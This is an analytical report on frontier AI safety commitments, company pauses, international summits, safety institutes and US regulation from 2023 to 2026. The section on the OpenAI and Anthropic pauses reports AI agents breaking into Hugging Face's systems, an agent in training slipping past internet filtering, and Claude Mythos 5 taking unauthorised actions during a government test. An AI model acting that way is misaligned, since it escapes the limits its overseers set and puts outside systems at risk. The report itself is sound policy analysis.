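| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

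The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, some by making them conditional on what competitors do. The four still rank above every other company because the Future of Life Institute grades how responsibly companies behave, not whether they keep their promises. Anthropic can therefore rank first despite abandoning its best-known promise, and a company can fail even if it never made one.

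Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Such a panel may well grade harshly, but that alone would lower every company's marks and leave the ranking much the same. The bottom four companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer the survey, so their low rankings may reflect worse practices, or the reviewers may have had less to give them credit for.

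Mistral told Axios that the AI Safety Index's method penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. This complaint is reasonable for some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised at Seoul. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

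### When OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test in July 2026. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research tasks where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way to execute code.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's definition of "critical" includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

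Two longer pauses at OpenAI and one at Anthropic became public over the next seven weeks:

| Pause | What set it off | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed 18 August | The Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, disclosed around 1 September | Two incidents reported in late July | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
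| OpenAI, September | An agent in training reached the public internet | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error to do whatever earns a reward, which can include cheating or causing harm.

The August pause was partial. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many tasks involving Astra were still on hold, while smaller training runs continued. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security rules and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored.

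Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic had suggested it had no need to pause, saying its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about two weeks later the company disclosed that it had paused training for several weeks, so the pause had probably begun before the Axios article appeared. In one of the incidents that led to the pause, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test after reasoning its way to the false conclusion that the live internet was a simulation. Anthropic responded by blocking most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It had already begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April.

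OpenAI's new controls failed within weeks. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and had tested the system further.

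The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers for weaknesses. A model also needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. On 24 October, more than three weeks after the pause ended, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart. Outsiders still have only OpenAI's account of what stopped and when.

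### Can a company stop if its rivals do not?

OpenAI disclosed its August pause without any promise from Anthropic, Google or a Chinese developer to pause too, and it did not invoke the competitor clause in its framework. It later said in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. So competition does not rule out every unilateral pause.

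But the pauses were short. OpenAI's two main pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and some of its work continued during them. Those 25 days are about an eighth of the seven-month American lead that Finke cites.

The companies also had selfish reasons to stop. A model that breaks into other people's computers exposes its developer to lawsuits and embarrassment, and both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Holding back a profitable model that had not yet caused an incident would be a harder test of a company's commitments, and none of the three pauses in the table was clearly such a case.

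OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development once a model reached the critical level, whether or not the company planned to release it. OpenAI applied this rule to some of its work on Astra when it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, and before Astra had hurt anyone. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also described the slowdown as required by the framework. This is the best evidence from 2026 that a written company promise changed what the company did, although the Hugging Face incident had happened only weeks earlier and may have made OpenAI more cautious.

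In February, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, but it later paused anyway after an alarming incident. The pause is therefore good evidence of how Anthropic reacts to such an incident, but very little evidence of how durable its promises are.

It is also unclear whether the two companies acted independently. Many of their employees had just signed the statement on pacing, which both companies endorsed, and Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but told her that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

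OpenAI has begun to build parts of such a system. *Control Room* describes a tool that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, which makes stopping easier but doesn't commit the company to stop. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI's November proposal goes further and would have all developers prove their safeguards at a series of capability thresholds, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold.

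### Separating rivalry between states from everything else

None of this evidence shows how much geopolitics affects whether companies keep their promises. Relations between the United States and China changed between 2024 and 2026, but so did the American government, the models' capabilities and the money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other for customers, and might have weakened their promises even if China had no AI industry.

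A better study would score the same promises several times before and after a sudden change in relations between states, such as a new export control. It would also need a comparison group of promises that the change should barely affect. Promises to protect children could serve this purpose, because keeping them would give a foreign rival little advantage, whereas keeping promises that slow development might let it catch up.

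Suppose compliance with the promises that slow development fell from 60% to 45%, while compliance with the promises about children fell from 58% to 50%. The estimated effect of the change in relations would be the difference between the two declines, 15 minus 8, or 7 percentage points. That estimate would be credible only if compliance with both kinds of promise had been following the same trend before relations changed.

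Seven points is about two indicators out of 30. Wang and colleagues' two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators for the average company, so an effect that small would be easy to miss. The team published its scores and evidence, so someone could repeat the exercise with documents from 2025 and 2026. New American state laws and the EU's rules would make the new scores harder to interpret, because these laws require some companies to disclose more whatever happens between governments. Scores based on public documents could then rise while companies became less willing to slow down.

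To assess the pauses, researchers would need to compare similar incidents when a foreign rival was close behind and when it was not. Three pauses within about two months, all by American companies that were ahead, are too few and too alike for that comparison. It would be more informative to see whether a company kept a model on hold after a Chinese developer had released a better one.

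## Summits, safety institutes and the United Nations, 2023 to 2026

Governments have also made promises to one another about frontier AI, mostly at summits. No government appears to have withdrawn its signature from a summit text, but the later texts are much weaker than the early ones.

### What governments signed

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and they worried about loss of control as well as misuse. They resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation but accepted that national approaches might differ.

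China's part was limited from the start. On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China discussed how governments and developers could work together on testing models. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten company names in the group, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul in May 2024. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, the most specific text of the series. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both. The ministers described two kinds of risk. A model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying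 itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which these risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement.

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Digital Watch, 2025), issued in Paris in February 2025, contains no thresholds. Its signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". The only risks they named were those "to information integrity". The ministers at Seoul had stated an ambition, not a duty, so calling this a breach would be harsh. Still, most companies that faced a similar deadline for their own thresholds did publish a framework.

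The fourth summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026 and was the first in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) notes in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Most of the declaration concerns access to AI, skills and economic development. One sentence seems to be adapted from the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of ways to address them, was "especially urgent". In the version that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published, "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The new wording replaces "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "important", and it omits the part about addressing the risks. The words "risk" and "safety" do not occur in the declaration, and "voluntary" occurs ten times.

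| Summit text | Who endorsed it | US | China | UK | Severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Weapons and loss of oversight, with thresholds to follow |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and blocs | No | Yes | No | Not mentioned |
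| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |

Published totals for the last two summits vary, partly because countries kept joining. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that three countries joined the New Delhi declaration in the three days after 21 February.

The two texts with the most signatures contain the least about severe risk. Downs and colleagues would have expected this, since a government loses nothing by endorsing a text that imposes no obligations on it. The American and Chinese signatures in New Delhi are therefore poor evidence that the two countries agree on safety.

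### Why the United States and Britain did not sign in Paris

Britain said it refused to sign the declaration because it was too weak. Twycross (2025), a minister writing to a member of the House of Lords, said the government agreed with much of the declaration, but that it "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that its decision was connected to the American one, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025).

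The United States declined to give its reasons, the Law Gazette reported. The nearest thing to an official explanation is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," he said, but "to talk about AI opportunity". He argued that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies.

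Vance's complaints were about European laws on online content and data protection, and the Paris statement would not have changed either. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a RUSI essay by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, offers more direct evidence. It cites a report in The Times that Washington had stipulated that the text should not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text leaves out existential risk but refers to the UN several times and has a passage on AI and energy. If The Times was right, the United States got one of its three demands and still refused to sign. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that many people suspected the language about diversity and inclusion was part of the reason.

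Britain refused because it wanted more about security in the text, while the Trump administration, judging by Vance's speech, refused because it wanted less regulation. The two refusals, which newspapers reported together, were therefore not a joint retreat from safety.

### New names and remits for the safety institutes

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the interior ministry, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in the same announcement that the institute's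 work "won't change".

That was not quite true of its work on society. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who feared that the narrower remit would leave "a whole range of harms" unaddressed. Kyle answered that other parts of his department already dealt with bias.

Kyle was more convincing about catastrophic risks. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, he cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people misusing them (Kyle, 2025). He had told the institute to test models from any source, open or closed. Loss of control, the most speculative concern at Bletchley, therefore remained a concern after the institute changed its name.

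On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). His explanation was more hostile to the old institute than Kyle's had been. CIO Dive quotes him complaining that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

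CAISI's new tasks look similar to the British ones. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). "Demonstrable" could exclude dangers that nobody has observed yet, which in 2025 might have included most forms of losing control of a model. There is less reason to exclude loss of control on those grounds after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026.

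The other new task was to look for "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI systems. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. Such findings can be accurate and useful to buyers, but an institute that grades a rival country's products is also taking part in the competition. Chinese developers have little reason to open their models to it.

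The centre stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which described it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing (NIST, 2025). Its agreements with developers continued under the new name and the new president. CAISI added three more in May 2026, bringing the total to five, and all five companies had joined the statement on testing at Bletchley. The administration thus extended one of the first summit's main practical ideas, although it rejected that summit's vocabulary.

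### The network and the shared report

The leaders at Seoul also stated a "shared ambition" to build an international network of these institutes. Its ten members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. They included the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China.

The network still operates, though less prominently, and Britain coordinates it. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, so its name, too, no longer includes the word "safety".

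The members' most concrete shared work is joint testing, in which several institutes run the same tests on a model and compare results. They first tried this on an open model from Meta, before the San Francisco meeting. By July 2025 they had reached a third exercise, on AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Much of the value is in learning how to test. If two institutes test the same model in different languages and disagree about whether it is safe, they need to know whether the difference comes from the model or from the tests. An international agreement that set thresholds would need answers to such questions, so this work could be useful later even if no government is asking for an agreement now.

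The International AI Safety Report has a similar history. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley as a shared account of the scientific evidence, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full report came out in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that the organisers in Paris relegated discussion of it to a back room. The second full report followed in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations backed it, but the United States, which had backed the first, did not.

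The report still has readers in government. Tanner and colleagues write that experts at a Brookings forum in July 2026 thought it had helped move international bodies towards a common list of risks. Some also said that its categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law. If that is right, a scientific report has brought some of the Bletchley agenda into China, even though China does not belong to the network.

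The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, followed the same pattern in 2026. In May its members updated the Hiroshima AI Process, under which AI developers report on how they manage risks. A month later, the G7 leaders did not mention it in their own texts.

### A treaty waiting for ratifications

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the only binding agreement of the period, and it has stalled between signature and ratification. Ratification often requires a vote in parliament and changes to domestic law, and so far only the EU has ratified the convention.

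At least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from the Council's member states, so the United States, which is not a member, could supply only one. This makes the treaty less exposed to American politics. European governments could bring it into force without the United States, and they are mostly responsible for the delay.

The treaty would not restrain frontier developers much even then. Its main obligations concern how public authorities use AI. Each party decides whether to apply them to private companies or address the risks they pose in another way. Parties need not apply the obligations to activities that protect their national security, and defence falls outside the treaty altogether. Canada and Japan signed the treaty in Paris on 11 February 2025, the day the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit statement. The United States, under Biden, and Britain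 had signed the treaty five months earlier, but neither has ratified it.

### How the great powers treated the UN

The United Nations General Assembly at first acted on AI by consensus. It adopted an American-led resolution on trustworthy AI without a vote in March 2024. In August 2025, again without a vote, it created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

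The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Yet the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration in the same month, perhaps because the declaration created no body that could publish findings Washington disliked.

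Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel, which published a preliminary report in the summer of 2026. It found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. It also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may not get clear evidence until it is too late. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the science. Leaving them out should make the panel harder for a hostile government to attack, but it also leaves governments free to accept the findings and do nothing.

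The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and was open to all 193 UN member states. The consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate, and many lack the computing power to use AI at scale, which helps explain the governments' preference.

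The United States took part at working level. A senior adviser from the White House science office spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU sent a director-general of the European Commission, who called for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. China had voted for the panel, and in the same month it gathered signatures for its own cooperation organisation in Shanghai.

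The UN panel has a three-year remit, but the UN dialogue that is supposed to discuss its reports has only one session left. Unless the General Assembly renews it, the dialogue will end without the United States having to withdraw from anything, and the panel will go on producing reports after the dialogue has ended.

### Was the project hollowed out?

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers of the Paris summit had "not so much deprioritised as excised" the discussion of risk. Researchers and companies presented security threats and safety frameworks in hotels around the city because the official programme had no place for them. Carvao (2025) similarly sees the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute as a move from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness".

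Others think the essential work survived because governments stopped calling it safety. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Ian Hogarth, chair of the British institute, said it had focused on security from the beginning. Ó hÉigeartaigh, though disappointed, advised against trying to bring the next summit back to Bletchley's goals. He thought the United States would more easily accept a narrow technical effort, separate from arguments about jobs, inclusion and investment.

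Some people who cared about governance also supported the change of language. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, criticised the summit but welcomed its move away from the "AI safety" framing. People mainly concerned with rights and fairness had already found Bletchley too narrow.

The record on testing favours the optimists. The American government now has agreements with five developers, up from two, and the British government was still testing frontier models in 2026. The Trump administration would probably not have expanded a programme that had AI safety in its name and worked on bias.

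At Seoul, ministers had planned both testing and thresholds that would settle in advance which results were unacceptable. Governments continued the testing, which adds information but does not slow anyone down, and let the thresholds lapse. When Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test in 2026, Anthropic decided for itself how to respond. No summit text required the company to pause or any government to make it pause.

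The pessimists exaggerate how much great-power cooperation there was to lose. China endorsed one general declaration in 2023 and was not in the testing group the next day. The United States and its friends have always done most of the technical work, so the survival of that work has done little to restrain a race between Washington and Beijing.

### What can the record prove about causes?

The summit series dropped "safety" from its title before Trump was elected. In May 2024, almost six months before the American election, the leaders at Seoul were already looking forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France. Trump's return to office and the rivalry with China are the obvious explanations for the weaker language, but the move away from "safety" did not begin with his election. The French could still have put strong language about risk in the text, despite the new title.

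Rival powers can evidently endorse the same text, at least when it requires nothing of them. China signed the Paris statement when the United States would not, but both signed in New Delhi while still in dispute over chips. No one weakened the security paragraph during the New Delhi summit itself, since the same wording appears in a revised draft dated nine days earlier, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026).

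Beyond such exclusions, comparing the four summits cannot isolate the effect of US-China relations, because no two summits differed only in that respect. Between Seoul and Paris, Britain and the United States both changed governments, and DeepSeek showed how quickly Chinese developers were catching up. The hosts also had different interests. France wanted investment in its AI industry and announced more than €109 billion of it. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* notes that the broader agenda served that aim but made consensus harder. India wanted access and development.

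Earlier drafts marked with each government's changes would be better evidence, because they would show who deleted the references to severe risk and whether anyone tried to restore them. The closest public substitute is the Times's second-hand account of the American demands in Paris.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a mild test of this idea. Two months later the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, outside both the summits and the UN. The break-in may have helped, but China was also preparing to host the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in November, and governments usually look for something to agree on before their leaders meet.

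## American rules since 2025

Most frontier developers are American, so the US government can change the rules they work under without consulting anyone abroad. Since January 2025 it has changed them mainly through presidential orders and one unusual letter from the Commerce Department. Three states have passed laws on frontier AI, but Congress has not.

### What ended with the 2023 order

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, required anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the protection of the model weights and the results of safety tests. It would also have required American cloud providers to report foreign customers who rented their computers to train powerful models. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed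 it.

The first duty ended at once, and the second had never taken effect because the Commerce Department had not finished the rule it required. The government lost a legal right to information, but neither duty would have let it stop a release. It still had the companies' voluntary promises and their testing agreements with the American safety institute.

### Thirty days of access

Federal policy stayed hands-off for over a year. Then in April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and Executive Order 14409 followed on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a model a "covered frontier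 model". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model was covered and give the government up to 30 days of access to it.

Those 30 days come before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", and that sharing may happen well before the public release. The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order gives no purpose for the access period beyond identifying covered models. It does not specify what officials should do if they find something dangerous.

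Legal commentators disagreed about the order's merits. Heath (2026) objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, that it provided the framework for a workable system but should have made participation mandatory.

The administration finished the framework in early August and decided not to publish it. According to Fortune (2026), the public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered, what thresholds it set or who the trusted partners were. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer is following it.

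Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies submit only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. The framework explicitly leaves open models, which anyone can download, unrestricted after release. Many leading Chinese models are open. One source told Axios that the scheme relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China did not care about that.

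### How an export control switched off an online model

On 12 June, ten days after the order and before the framework existed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, which Anthropic had released to the public days earlier. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he forbade Anthropic to give foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

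American export law covers more than goods that cross a border. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague, the law can treat this as an export to the colleague's country. The law is harder to apply to an online model, because the model stays on the company's servers while the user sends questions and receives answers.

The law firm analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) explains that the department had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 stating that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no underlying technology or source code. The June letter instead treated access to the model as a release of controlled technology, so every foreign user needed a licence.

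Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a rule requiring a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but they found no precedent for applying the rule to every foreigner in the world.

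They also noted that Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department authority over remote access. This suggests that the department did not already have that authority. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

The Commerce Department often sends such letters privately to chip companies, usually about particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. It also contrasts the letter with the administration's May 2025 decision to rescind Biden's AI export rule as too burdensome.

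Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Another firm, Spencer Fane, explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time. Some of Anthropic's staff were also foreign. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration, which revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter.

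The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) mentions another explanation for the shutdown, a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Some observers suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge whether the danger justified the shutdown.

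The episode may also have made voluntary testing less attractive. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the American government and the British institute to test Fable's safeguards, but Washington still ordered it to withdraw the model. Other developers could conclude that early access gives officials information to use against them and offers no protection.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, but it kept the restrictions on Fable. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, according to the policy database Digital Policy Alert. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable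 5 export restrictions*, referred to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. It did not concede that the department had exceeded its authority, so he or a successor could try to impose such controls again.

### What users and governments abroad lost

Users abroad lost both models for up to 19 days. The order covered all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose, so even allied governments and the British testers who had just examined Fable would have needed licences.

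Americans also lost access to Mythos 5, but American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure were the first to regain it. A model that finds software flaws is most valuable to people who can repair their systems before attackers get a similar one, so a bank or hospital abroad was at a disadvantage in the meantime.

Meanwhile, the State Department was promoting American AI to other governments. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership" at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June. Fable was unavailable in all 35 countries at the time.

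War on the Rocks warns that unpredictable interruptions push foreign companies and governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) also predicted that the new restrictions would help Chinese rivals. Neither source gives figures on how many customers switched, and 19 days is a short time to replace a supplier. Still, a foreign government now has to allow for Washington cutting off its access without warning.

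### Licensing by another name

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now operates a "de facto" licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the unpublished framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for the summit commitments because, if the framework forbids such sharing, the British institute could lose the early access that much of its testing depends on.

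The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's measures together amount to a licensing system, although no single measure created one. The administration decides what standard a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public does.

Conner's best evidence concerns OpenAI. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. Conner infers that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. His inference is plausible, since the company clearly did not want the delay.

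Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. He objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of any statute. Under the present arrangement, a president could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's without explaining either decision. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and access to the courts.

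He also calls the June letter a "stark contradiction" of the executive order, which disclaims mandatory licensing. The contradiction is less clear legally, because the disclaimer applies only to what that section of the order authorises, and Lutnick relied on a separate export statute. But companies that had read the disclaimer as a promise learned within ten days that it gave them little protection.

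The contrary view is that this oversight is stricter than any pledge provided. Under the Seoul commitments, a company decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold. In June 2026 the government made a company withdraw a model that the company said served hundreds of millions of people. When the review was only a proposal, the free-market James Madison Institute complained that it looked "arguably more intrusive" than what Trump had scrapped in January 2025. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by late June some people in the industry were yearning for Biden-style regulation.

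Strict oversight can still be unreliable. A company cannot design a model to meet a standard it is not allowed to read, and the public cannot know whether officials will act on the next dangerous model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime because it is arbitrary and comes after release. Conner's description fits how the government treated two leading developers that summer, but two cases within a month do not show that every later model needed permission.

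### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House accord that Amodei later compared to his plan for embedded evaluators. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to maintain internal controls and have an outside auditor assess them. A committee of each company's board would review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

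The companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors, and deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. These dates make compliance easier to check than it was under the 2023 White House commitments. The quality of the audits will be harder to judge, and Karpf's doubts about who pays the evaluators apply to auditors too.

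### State laws that enforce a company's own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives company promises some legal force. As enacted, it requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315.

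But SB 53 holds a developer to the current version of its framework, which the developer may rewrite if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Suppose a company's framework requires it to pause training when its safeguards are not ready. If the company keeps training without changing the framework, California can fine it, though even the maximum fine is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. If it first deletes the pause requirement and explains why, as Anthropic did in February 2026, it has not broken the law.

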